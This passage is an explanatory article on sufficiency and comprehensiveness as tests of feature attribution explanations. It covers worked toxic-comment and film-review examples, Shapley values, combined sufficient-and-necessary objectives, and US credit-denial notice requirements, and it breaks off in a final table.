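# Sufficiency and comprehensiveness as tests of feature attribution explanations

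## Reduced and full explanations of a prediction

A feature attribution explanation describes which parts of an input mattered to a machine learning model's prediction. It usually takes the form of highlighted words for a text classifier, highlighted regions for an image classifier, or a short list of reasons for a credit-scoring model. Some explanations contain just enough of the input to support the prediction, while others are meant to contain everything the prediction depended on.

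Take an invented comment from the discussion page of an online encyclopedia, which a moderation model labels a personal attack. One explanation marks a single insult:

> Learn to read, you **moron**. Only a liar would write this article.

Another marks both:

> Learn to read, you **moron**. Only a **liar** would write this article.

Suppose either insult would have been enough for the model to classify the comment as an attack. Marking only "moron" gives a reduced explanation, which is cut down to features that are enough to support the prediction. Marking both words gives a full explanation, which includes all the evidence, even what the prediction didn't need. This is an example of redundancy, where several pieces of evidence would each support the prediction alone.

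Redundancy is common in abusive text. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, asked students to mark the personal attacks in a sample of Wikipedia comments, and 29% of the comments with any attack had more than one. The researchers worried that if a moderator took down a comment and its writer saw only "moron" marked, the writer could reasonably conclude that "liar" was acceptable.

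### From scores to a rationale

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "attack" and "not an attack". It typically computes a probability for each class and outputs the most probable class. The probability of that class is the model's confidence. A feature is any unit of the input that one can keep or remove, such as a word in a comment, a region of an image, or the income field in a loan application.

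An attribution method gives every feature a number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes these numbers as a vector that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the features. A comment of *d* words gets a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d). LIME, a widely used method, gets the numbers by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on variations of the input. SHAP averages what each feature adds to different combinations of the other features. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a neutral input to the real one. These methods can disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings. An attribution vector therefore needs checking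 against the model before anyone relies on it.

A rationale is a subset of the features, without scores. The usual way to get one from an attribution vector is to sort the features by score and take the top *k* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Suppose a method gives "moron" a score of 0.46, "liar" 0.41 and every other word close to 0. Here the choice of *k* determines whether the reader gets the reduced explanation (*k* = 1) or the full one (*k* = 2).

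*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of seven English text datasets with human-marked rationales, sets *k* for each dataset to the average length of those rationales. This is a sensible default for comparing methods across a dataset, but it doesn't account for how much evidence a particular input contains.

### The two scores

DeYoung and colleagues also introduced the standard formulas for the two criteria. In these formulas, *x* is the input, *R* is the rationale and *s* is the probability of the class the model originally predicted. That class stays fixed, even if another class has the highest probability after the input changes.

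SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(only R kept)

COMP(R) = s(x) − s(R removed)

The sufficiency score is the fall in the model's confidence when only the rationale is kept. If the rationale is enough to support the prediction, confidence falls little, so lower scores are better. The comprehensiveness score is the fall in confidence when the rationale is removed from the input. Higher scores are better here, because confidence should fall sharply if the rationale held everything the prediction depended on. The two scores are easy to misread because their formulas look almost the same but are interpreted in opposite directions.

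Some invented numbers for the comment show how they behave. The model's confidence on the whole comment is 0.97.

| Rationale | s(only R kept) | SUFF (lower is better) | s(R removed) | COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "moron" | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| "moron", "liar" | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| "this", "article" | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

The reduced explanation does about as well as the full one on sufficiency, but about as badly as two irrelevant words on comprehensiveness. Its comprehensiveness score is low because "liar" still supported the prediction after "moron" was removed, not because "moron" is bad evidence. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean either that the rationale has the wrong words or that it has the right words and the input contains others like them. The sufficiency score distinguishes these two cases (0.93 against 0.02), but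 it barely distinguishes the reduced explanation from the full one.

Both scores depend on the rationale's length. A rationale that marks the entire comment has a perfect sufficiency score of 0, since keeping only the rationale leaves the input unchanged. The comprehensiveness test then removes the whole comment, which leaves the model no evidence. Neither score means much unless the reader also knows how much of the input the rationale covers.

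Both scores can also be negative. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* that a negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident without the supposedly important features, which counts against the explanation. A negative sufficiency score means the model was more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole input, which supports the claim that the rationale is enough.

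Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favor different rationales, even when the rationales are equally long. Shanklin and colleagues prove this by constructing a four-feature model in which adding a feature never lowers the model's output. Rescaled to a probability, the output for the full input is 1.00. Keeping only features 2 and 3 gives 0.35 and removing them gives 0.25, so their sufficiency score is 0.65 and their comprehensiveness score is 0.75. For features 3 and 4, the corresponding probabilities are 0.30 and 0.05, and the scores are 0.70 and 0.95. Features 2 and 3 have the better (lower) sufficiency score, while features 3 and 4 have the better (higher) comprehensiveness score. Reporting only one score therefore partly determines which rationale is judged better.

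### Faithful, plausible, useful

Both scores test faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on an input. Faithfulness is easily confused with plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider good evidence. Most readers would mark "moron" and "liar" as the evidence in the example comment. If the model had relied on the word "you" instead, those two words would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

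Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They describe a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. In this case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They concluded that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them.

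An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give an extreme, fictional example of a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more of the correct predictions and fewer of the wrong ones. Their decisions improve even though the highlights always misrepresent the model.

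Recent measurements also show that plausibility and faithfulness can differ. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small hate speech classifiers in several different ways and scored the rationales of each. Among the versions they list for HateXplain, an English dataset, the one with the highest comprehensiveness score (0.479) had nearly the lowest overlap with human rationales, 0.141 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The version with the best overlap (0.557) had a lower comprehensiveness score (0.380) but a better sufficiency score (−0.010 against 0.067). These figures make it hard to defend using plausibility as a stand-in for faithfulness, or the reverse, but they do not establish that greater plausibility reduces faithfulness, because they come from different trained models.

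High faithfulness scores do not guarantee that an explanation is useful. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as separate dimensions. Sun examined whether highlighted words reveal how a language model uses the context supplied with a question, and found that highly faithful highlights did not necessarily do so.

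### Where the criteria came from

Sufficiency came before comprehensiveness. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together, one to select words from a text and the other to make the prediction from those words alone. The selection, called a rationale, had to be short and lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. For a beer review with five stars for appearance, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Training penalised every selected word and every break between selected phrases. Once one phrase was enough, adding another that supported the same rating did not improve the objective.

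For content moderation that is the wrong incentive, and Carton and colleagues asked for all the evidence instead, adding a network that searched the unselected text for signs of an attack. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, then wrote the requirements down as formal conditions. With *Y* for the correct label, *X* for the text, *R* for the rationale and *Rᶜ* for the text left out, sufficiency requires

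p(Y | R) = p(Y | X),

so that the rationale predicts the label as well as the whole text does. Comprehensiveness requires

H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h,

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *h* is a fixed margin. In words, the leftover text must leave the label more uncertain than the rationale does, by at least that margin. A compactness condition limits the number of words and of breaks, since otherwise the whole text would be a trivially sufficient rationale.

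Yu and colleagues also checked the leftover text because two networks trained together can develop a code, a problem separate from redundancy. For example, the selecting network could pick the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predicting network could then recover the label from the word's position, whatever the word is. This rationale would be sufficient and as compact as possible, but it wouldn't explain what makes a review negative or positive. All the real evidence would be in the leftover text, which the comprehensiveness condition tests.

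DeYoung and colleagues turned these conditions on training into measurements that anyone can make on a trained classifier. They measured the fall in the model's confidence in its own prediction, right or wrong, instead of uncertainty about the correct label. They presented the formulas as a starting point and did not claim that they were the best available. Their benchmark also calls a human rationale "comprehensive" if annotators have marked all the supporting evidence. Agreement with such a rationale is a measure of plausibility, whereas the comprehensiveness score does not use human rationales.

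Both scores are still standard in 2026. Sun calls them the common way to test highlighted words for faithfulness. Muscato and colleagues apply them to hate speech. Tropeano and colleagues use them to test whether removing attention layers from five language models in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families damages the explanations.

However, some papers use these names without keeping the original formulas. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), on explanations in a language other than the input's, reports sufficiency with higher as better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), which adapts both scores to generated text, reverses both directions, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are better.

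Some papers use different formulas. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) defines sufficiency as 1 minus the absolute change in probability, so the reduced explanation's sufficiency score of 0.02 would become 0.98. It defines comprehensiveness as the share of cited features that change the probability by at least 0.10 when each is masked on its own. In the example comment, removing "moron" alone changes the probability by 0.03. If removing "liar" alone changed it by a similar amount, the full explanation would score 0 for comprehensiveness under this definition, compared with 0.92 under ERASER's.

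## Deciding what the explanation claims

A rationale is only a set of features. When an explanation marks "moron", the reader can't tell from the mark alone whether that word was enough for the prediction or whether the prediction would have changed without it. The sufficiency score tests the first claim, and the comprehensiveness score tests the second. Two small constructed cases show that a rationale can pass either test and fail the other.

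### Duplicate evidence and joint evidence

If the abusive comment contained only its two redundant insults, the model's confidence that it is an attack might be 0.95 with both, 0.93 with either one alone and 0.05 with neither.

Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the two-word film review "not good" as negative with a confidence of 0.95. Deleting "not" leaves "good", and the probability of the negative class falls to 0.05. Deleting "good" leaves "not", which has no effect on the classifier's output by itself, so the probability is 0.50, as it is for an empty review. Both words are therefore necessary for the original prediction.

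| Input | Rationale | SUFF (lower is better) | COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two insults | "moron" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Two insults | "moron", "liar" | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| "not good" | "not" | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| "not good" | "good" | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| "not good" | "not", "good" | 0.00 | 0.45 |

As in the longer comment, marking one insult scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Marking only "not" in the review gives a comprehensiveness score of 0.90, the same as marking both insults, though it omits half the evidence. A high comprehensiveness score can mean either that the rationale held all the evidence or that it held one part without which the rest is useless.

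Adding the missing word "good" to the review's rationale lowers its comprehensiveness score from 0.90 to 0.45, because deleting only "not" turns the review into praise, while deleting both words leaves the classifier undecided. Choosing the rationale with the highest comprehensiveness score would therefore leave out "good", which the prediction needs.

In these cases, each score reveals an omission that the other doesn't. A missing duplicate shows up in the comprehensiveness score (0.02 for "moron"), and a missing partner shows up in the sufficiency score (0.45 for "not"). But a rationale can score well on both and still leave out evidence. Suppose a comment contains three mild insults, and the model's confidence in flagging it is 0.95 when at least two of them are present and 0.05 otherwise. A rationale that marks any two of the insults has a sufficiency score of 0 and a comprehensiveness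 score of 0.90, and so does a rationale that marks all three. Leaving out the third insult changes neither score, even though it is as much a part of the evidence as the other two.

### The rest of the input as a rationale

The two scores are really one measurement applied to opposite parts of the input. A removal operation is the rule for what stands in place of removed features, such as deletion or a mask token. If both scores use the same removal operation, then keeping only the rationale is the same as removing everything outside it. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) states the equivalence for attribution vectors: selecting the top *k* of *n* features means removing the bottom *n* − *k*. Write *Rᶜ* for the features outside the rationale *R*. Then

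SUFF(Rᶜ) = s(x) − s(only Rᶜ kept) = s(x) − s(R removed) = COMP(R).

The comprehensiveness score of a rationale is therefore the sufficiency score of the words it leaves out. A high score means that those words would make a poor rationale. In the table, the comprehensiveness score of "not" and the sufficiency score of "good" are both 0.90 for this reason. This equality no longer holds if a programmer deletes words for one score and masks them for the other.

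The identity also works in the opposite direction. A rationale's sufficiency score is the fall in confidence when the surrounding text is removed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) observes that researchers use the score to rank attribution methods, although it remains unclear what a high or low value means in absolute terms. The paper concludes from its experiments that the score captures the effect of the text outside the rationale, as the identity would suggest.

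The identity explains why the two criteria give opposite rankings in the four-feature model of Shanklin and colleagues. Before rescaling, the output for the full input is 20, and the disagreement comes entirely from four other outputs.

| Features kept | Model output |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Sufficiency depends on the output for the rationale alone, which is 7 for {2, 3} and 6 for {3, 4}, so {2, 3} scores better (13 against 14). Comprehensiveness depends on the output for the features that remain when the rationale is removed. Removing {2, 3} leaves {1, 4}, with an output of 5, and removing {3, 4} leaves {1, 2}, with an output of 1, so {3, 4} scores better (19 against 15). The rule that adding a feature never lowers the output only constrains sets when one contains the other. It doesn't relate a pair's output to the output for the remaining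 pair, so the two tests can rank the rationales differently.

Shanklin and colleagues also applied a third criterion, explanation infidelity, to the same model. It measures how badly an attribution vector predicts the change in output when someone alters the input. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution vector with exactly those numbers has an infidelity of 0, the best possible. Yet its two highest features, {1, 2}, do worse than both other pairs on sufficiency, with a score of 19, and on comprehensiveness, with a score of 14. Feature 1 has a large effect when the other three features are present but hardly any when only feature 2 is.

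### Faithful to which claim

Shanklin and colleagues think such conflicts should be expected. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and accuracy can be judged only for a definite claim, which a rationale doesn't come with. A reader can take a rationale to mean that the prediction depends on the marked features, or that those features are enough to support it. An attribution vector has more possible readings. It might forecast how the output moves when each feature changes, rank the features by importance, or select a set of them. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't decide between these readings, so the choice has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

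The ranking reverses in the four-feature model even though the model has no measurement error. This counts against one of two other possible diagnoses, that the criteria are imperfect measurements of one quantity. If they were, better measurement should bring them into agreement.

The other possibility is that researchers disagree more deeply about what accuracy requires. One might hold that an explanation is accurate only if the model's internal computation uses the features it names, while another accepts evidence from the model's outputs alone. But Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find that all of them compare the model's output on the original input with its output on altered inputs. The criteria differ in which altered inputs they use, which response counts in the explanation's favor, and how they combine the results.

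This reply is weaker than the one about measurement, because the common form covers only criteria based on the outputs of a fixed model. It excludes, for example, tests that retrain the model after removing features. The eight criteria share a standard partly because they were selected this way, and a researcher who cares about internal computation could reject all of them. The diagnosis still seems right for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, since both use the same kind of evidence.

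In the moderation example, marking only "moron" could mislead the person who wrote the comment. But it would be a good answer for a moderator who asks only whether the comment contains anything that breaks the rules, because the claim that "moron" is enough on its own answers that question.

### Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets

The choice between claims also arises in the methods that produce explanations. Camburu and her coauthors compared two families of them, using models simple enough to write out as a few rules. One family computes Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine adding the features to an empty input one at a time, and recording how much the output changes when a given feature enters. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. With *n* features and *v(S)* for the output when only the set *S* is present, the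 value of feature *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *j*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. The values of all the features add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for the empty one.

The other family looks for a minimal sufficient subset, meaning a set of features that alone gives (almost) the same prediction as the full input and contains no smaller set that does.

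*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that returns 0.9 if a text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The paper's other models score beer reviews by attaching each sentiment word to the nearest aspect of the beer, such as taste or smell.

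| Text | Output | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was good, it was actually nice." | 0.7 | nice 0.40, good 0.30 | {nice} |
| "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." | 0.9 | good 0.417, nice 0.367, very 0.116 | {very, good} |
| "Tastes good, refreshing." | 0.6 | Tastes 0.40, good 0.10, refreshing 0.10 | {Tastes, good} or {Tastes, refreshing} |
| "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." | 1.0 | amazing 0.52, good 0.40, bad −0.23, smell 0.15, appearance 0.12, taste 0.03 | {amazing, appearance} |

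In the first text, "nice" alone accounts for the 0.7, so one can argue that it is the only important word. But without "nice" the model would still have returned 0.6 because of "good", so one can also argue that "good" matters. In the second text, "nice" has about three times the Shapley value of "very", but the minimal sufficient subset includes "very" and omits "nice".

Both kinds of explanation lose information. A reader who sees only 0.40 for "nice" and 0.30 for "good" can't tell whether the model needed both words or only one. The minimal sufficient subset shows this, but for the beer review with three aspects it drops a good smell and a bad taste that cancel out exactly. The model used both, and a user might well want to know that. The Shapley values include the smell and the taste but don't show that they cancel exactly. "Tastes good, refreshing." has two minimal sufficient subsets,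 and many methods return only one.

The two constructed cases from the start of this section show clearly what is lost in Shapley values. Each insult gets 0.45, half of the total 0.90. In "not good", the word "not" gets 0.45 and "good" gets 0. "Good" lowers the probability of the negative class by 0.45 when it enters first and raises it by 0.45 when it enters after "not". These effects average to 0, so a reader who dropped every feature with a value of 0 would drop "good", even though the prediction depends on it.

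Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, prove a more symmetrical version for credit records. They measure how much a field changes the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment) once the rest of the record is known. If a record contains two copies of the same delinquency indicator, each copy adds zero because the other already supplies the information. If two fields are informative only in combination, each adds the whole effect, so the sum counts it twice. In both cases, the Shapley value of each field is half the total effect, which avoids the double counting but gives duplicate fields and interdependent fields the same numbers.

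Camburu and colleagues leave the choice of method to users, and suggest that showing both kinds of explanation can be better than showing only one. For the first film text, the two together show that "nice" was enough and that "good" was redundant but otherwise informative.

### Asking for both at once

If each criterion misses something, an obvious remedy is to demand both. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, turned this into an optimization problem. Let *f(x)* be the model's prediction. Let *f_S(x)* be the average prediction when one fixes the features in *S* and fills in the others with values drawn from a reference distribution, and let *f_∅(x)* be the average when one fills in everything. With absolute differences as the measure of distance, they define two gaps:

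Δsuf(S) = | f(x) − f_S(x) |

Δnec(S) = | f_Sᶜ(x) − f_∅(x) |

A set is sufficient if the first gap is at most some tolerance ε, and necessary if the second is. Necessity in this sense is close to comprehensiveness but has a different target. A comprehensiveness score improves the further confidence falls. The necessity gap shrinks as the leftovers become uninformative, so that the prediction returns to its baseline without overshooting. This repairs the odd result for "not good". With a baseline of 0.50, removing "not" leaves a gap of 0.45 and removing both words leaves none, so the complete rationale no longer looks worse than "not" alone. (Marking only "good" also leaves no gap, since "not" is uninformative by itself, so necessity can't guarantee completeness either.)

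The combined objective is

α × Δsuf(S) + (1 − α) × Δnec(S),

minimized over sets of at most τ features, where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only sufficiency counts, and at α = 0 only necessity. With α = 0.5, every one-word rationale in the two constructed cases has an objective of 0.45, and both two-word rationales have 0. So the objective handles those cases well. It still fails on the model that needs two of three insults, where marking any two already gives 0 and the size limit gives no reason to add the third.

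An objective value of ε guarantees a sufficiency gap of at most ε/α and a necessity gap of at most ε/(1 − α). If the value is 0.05, α = 0.5 limits both gaps to 0.10, but α = 0.9 allows a necessity gap of up to 0.50. Whoever sets α therefore has to decide which claim matters more, because the mathematics doesn't determine that choice.

Bharti and colleagues also show when sufficient and necessary sets must overlap. Suppose one set is sufficient and stays sufficient whatever features are added to it, and another set is necessary. If they had no features in common, the features outside the necessary set would include the whole sufficient set. The prediction from those features would then have to be within ε of both the original prediction and the baseline, which is impossible if the original and the baseline are more than 2ε apart. When both sets keep their property as features are added, some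 set satisfies both criteria and is smaller than the two sizes added together.

If the whole set *S* is one player and everything else is the other, minimizing the objective with α = 0.5 also maximizes a lower bound on the Shapley value of *S*. This bound applies to the set as a whole and doesn't determine how to divide credit among the features inside it.

The 2024 preprint *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* describes experiments on tabular data and images. The tabular experiments used a synthetic regression task with ten features and a model that predicted whether Californians earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers explained predictions for 100 new cases in each task while moving α from 0 to 1. With at most three features allowed, the selected set changed steadily as α rose. With nine of ten allowed in the regression task, it changed little until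 α passed 0.8, which makes sense because nearly all the features fit within the limit.

A classifier had learned to detect hemorrhages in brain scans from a collection of 752,803 scans. In the scans the researchers displayed, sufficient sets covered one or two hemorrhages but never all of them, while necessary sets covered at least part of every one. In a comparison on 20 scans, four existing attribution methods (Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Guided Grad-CAM and h-Shap) often produced sufficient sets, but none produced necessary sets. Combining the criteria gave sets with both properties, but these sets were larger. In one scan, masking the necessary set lowered the prediction to about 0.64, the model's output for the average image. "Uninformative" here means a return to that output, so masking a necessary set need not reverse a diagnosis.

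On photographs of celebrities, the sufficient set for "smiling" was the mouth. When Bharti and colleagues kept everything except the mouth and generated new faces from what remained, the faces still smiled, because the cheeks and eyes also show a smile. The necessary set added mainly the dimples and eyes, and when they removed it, about half of the generated faces had no smile. The experiments show that the two criteria select visibly different parts of ordinary images, but they don't establish which set would serve a radiologist better, because they included no user tests.

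The criteria diverge for recent language models as well as for those small, older image classifiers. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, four of them GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. In one task, the model used a profile of 18 fields to match a client with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt that contained three or four risky passages. Each time, the model named the three factors that had influenced it most.

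To get a necessity score, the researchers then changed one factor at a time and counted how often the output changed. For a sufficiency score, they kept one factor, removed the other changeable ones, and counted how often the output stayed the same. Across models, the necessity and sufficiency rankings of the named factors had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.35 for the advisors and 0.38 to 0.87 for the risky prompts, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each score rests on three trials and so can take only four values, but coarse scoring alone is unlikely to explain a correlation of 0.18.

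The choice of criterion also affected the assessment of the models' own explanations. Claude Sonnet 5's stated order agreed about equally well with necessity in the two tasks (0.571 and 0.573), but its agreement with sufficiency was 0.273 for the advisors and 0.698 for the prompts. An evaluator who reported only necessity would conclude that its explanations were equally reliable in both tasks.

### Principal reasons for a denied loan

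US lenders must answer these questions in practice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that denies an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the "principal reasons". It doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

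A lender's denial notice is neither a reduced nor a full explanation. The advice about four reasons favors a short list, but the notice must include every principal reason. The rule for automatic denials comes closest to sufficiency. If a lender's system rejects every applicant with a bankruptcy, and rejects someone for that reason, the notice must name the bankruptcy.

Sufficiency alone would be a dangerous standard for credit denial notices. Congress required these notices partly because it expected lenders who must explain their decisions to discriminate less. Suppose a protected characteristic and a short credit history would each have led to a denial on its own. A notice that named only the credit history would pass a sufficiency test, and the applicant would not learn about the discrimination. A comprehensiveness test would expose the omission, because the lender would still deny the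 application if the credit history were longer.

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure based on Shapley values. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, compare the declined application with a reference profile that the lender would have approved. They take the difference between the two in log-odds of default and divide it among the factors. With two factors, the share of the first is

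E₁ = ½ { [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)] },

where *f* is the log-odds, *D* marks a value from the declined application and *A* a value from the approved profile. In words, one switches the first factor from approved to declined while the other stays declined, does it again while the other stays approved, and averages the two changes. The lender then names the factors with the largest shares.

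Shanklin and colleagues constructed an applicant for whom this works badly. A short credit history and high utilization (the share of available credit in use) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The formula splits the joint effect evenly, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilization would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilization figure were a reporting error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

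One can score the possible notices by the two criteria, using the approved profile in place of removed factors and measuring in log-odds.

| Two-reason notice | Sum of Shapley shares | SUFF (lower is better) | COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, delinquency | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Credit history, inquiries | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Credit history, utilization | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

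Utilization could replace credit history in the second and third rows without changing the numbers. For this applicant, sufficiency and the Shapley procedure lead to the same notice. Comprehensiveness leads to a notice that lists delinquency and one of the two interacting factors. That notice is more useful to someone looking for an error or something to improve, but it omits the other interacting factor, so the applicant wouldn't learn that the two acted together. A notice with four reasons would avoid this by naming every factor, though real scoring models often have more than four.

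Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone fails for redundant factors, so lenders should not necessarily use that rule. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so the rule gives no credit to either. Dividing the effect between them is better in that case. They conclude that the purposes of the notice are a reason against the Shapley ranking but do not provide a replacement for it.

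The purposes of the notice give more guidance on which reference profile to use. Nair and colleagues allow several choices, including the median applicant and the nearest point at which the lender would approve the loan, while their own example uses a favorable profile at the 75th percentile of every factor. Shanklin and colleagues favor a reference close to the passing score, because applicants need to know where they fell short of approval, not how they differ from an excellent borrower. The official interpretation lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as an acceptable method, but it also lists comparison with all applicants.

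Explanations can differ even when the reference is near the passing score. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and a utilization of 53 percent, then used the same model to compare this applicant with two reference groups. When the reference was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the gap. Revolving credit contributed most when the reference was passing applicants who had similar delinquency histories and an average utilization of 27 percent.

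The legal duty to give reasons remains, because the amendments to Regulation B that took effect on July 21, 2026 did not change the notices. The amendments removed liability for disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programs, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

Colorado has chosen a different kind of disclosure. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. That would help the applicant with the misreported utilization, without anyone having to decide which factors were principal. But a list of all the data doesn't explain the decision, just as a rationale that marks the entire comment is always sufficient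 but doesn't show what mattered.

### Whether one criterion must be correct

One could object that this makes faithfulness sound like a matter of taste, when a model is a fixed function that either used a feature or didn't. By this argument, if two criteria rank the same explanations differently, one of them must be wrong, and researchers should find out which.

The film model of Camburu and colleagues is a good test of this because its rules are fully known. Given "The movie was good, it was actually nice.", it returns 0.7 because of "nice". Without "nice", it would have returned 0.6 because of "good". Even complete knowledge of these rules doesn't settle whether "good" belongs in the explanation.

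The objection has some force against tests that use only the model's outputs. Another model in the same paper scores only the taste of a beer, and its input is "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." With only "Tastes" and the second "amazing" left, the model attaches that "amazing" to the taste because "smell" is gone. The pair therefore counts as a minimal sufficient subset. On the full input, though, the model attached the second "amazing" to the smell and ignored it when scoring taste. An explanation that cites it as evidence about taste is wrong, but it passes a sufficiency test. So some disagreements between an explanation and a criterion are errors of the criterion, but neither of the two answers about "good" and "nice" comes from such an error.

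Shapley values are the usual candidate for the one correct answer, because they are the only way of dividing a total that satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking axioms. But they are unique only if we want to divide a total and have already chosen which total to divide. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example in which the missing fields leave the log-odds equally likely to be 0 or 4. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, while averaging the probabilities and then converting to log-odds gives 1.05, and the axioms don't determine which to use.

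Appeals to intuition haven't settled the matter either. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, told participants a story about three people with scores of 5, 4 and 0 who earn money according to the highest score. All the participants divided the credit as 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee reported neither the number of participants nor their instructions. The participants were also dividing earnings among people, a task for which fairness is the obvious standard. Someone asked instead to explain why the payment was 5 could reasonably answer that one person had scored 5.

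*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, complete and stable across different trained models. The theorem concerns conflicts between models, so it doesn't directly show that sufficiency and comprehensiveness must conflict within a single model. But it is another reason not to assume that one ranking can meet several demands just because each is reasonable.

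An explanation can still be right or wrong, because once someone has specified the claim, the removal operation and the reference, the model's outputs determine whether the claim is true. For example, marking "moron" is right if the claim is that this word was enough for the model to flag the comment, but wrong if the claim is that the comment would have passed without it. The danger is that a company could choose the claim after seeing the scores and report whichever criterion makes its explanations look best. Evaluators should therefore write down what readers are supposed to learn from an explanation before computing anything.

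## Producing a reduced and a full explanation

The quickest way to produce a rationale, reduced or full, is to take the top *k* features of an attribution vector. Almost all the computation goes into the attributions. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) report in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a simple gradient method needs one forward and backward pass through the model, Integrated Gradients needs hundreds, and LIME needs thousands of forward passes.

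### Why the top *k* need not be the best *k*

Each attribution score applies to a single feature, whereas a rationale is a set of features. Suppose a comment contains two insults, "moron" and "liar", and a threat, "regret". With all three words removed, the model gives a 0.05 probability of an attack. Including either insult adds 0.60, including the other as well adds nothing, and including the threat adds 0.25, so the whole comment gets 0.90. The Shapley values are 0.30 for each insult and 0.25 for the threat.

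| Two-word rationale | Sum of Shapley values | SUFF (lower is better) | COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "moron", "liar" | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
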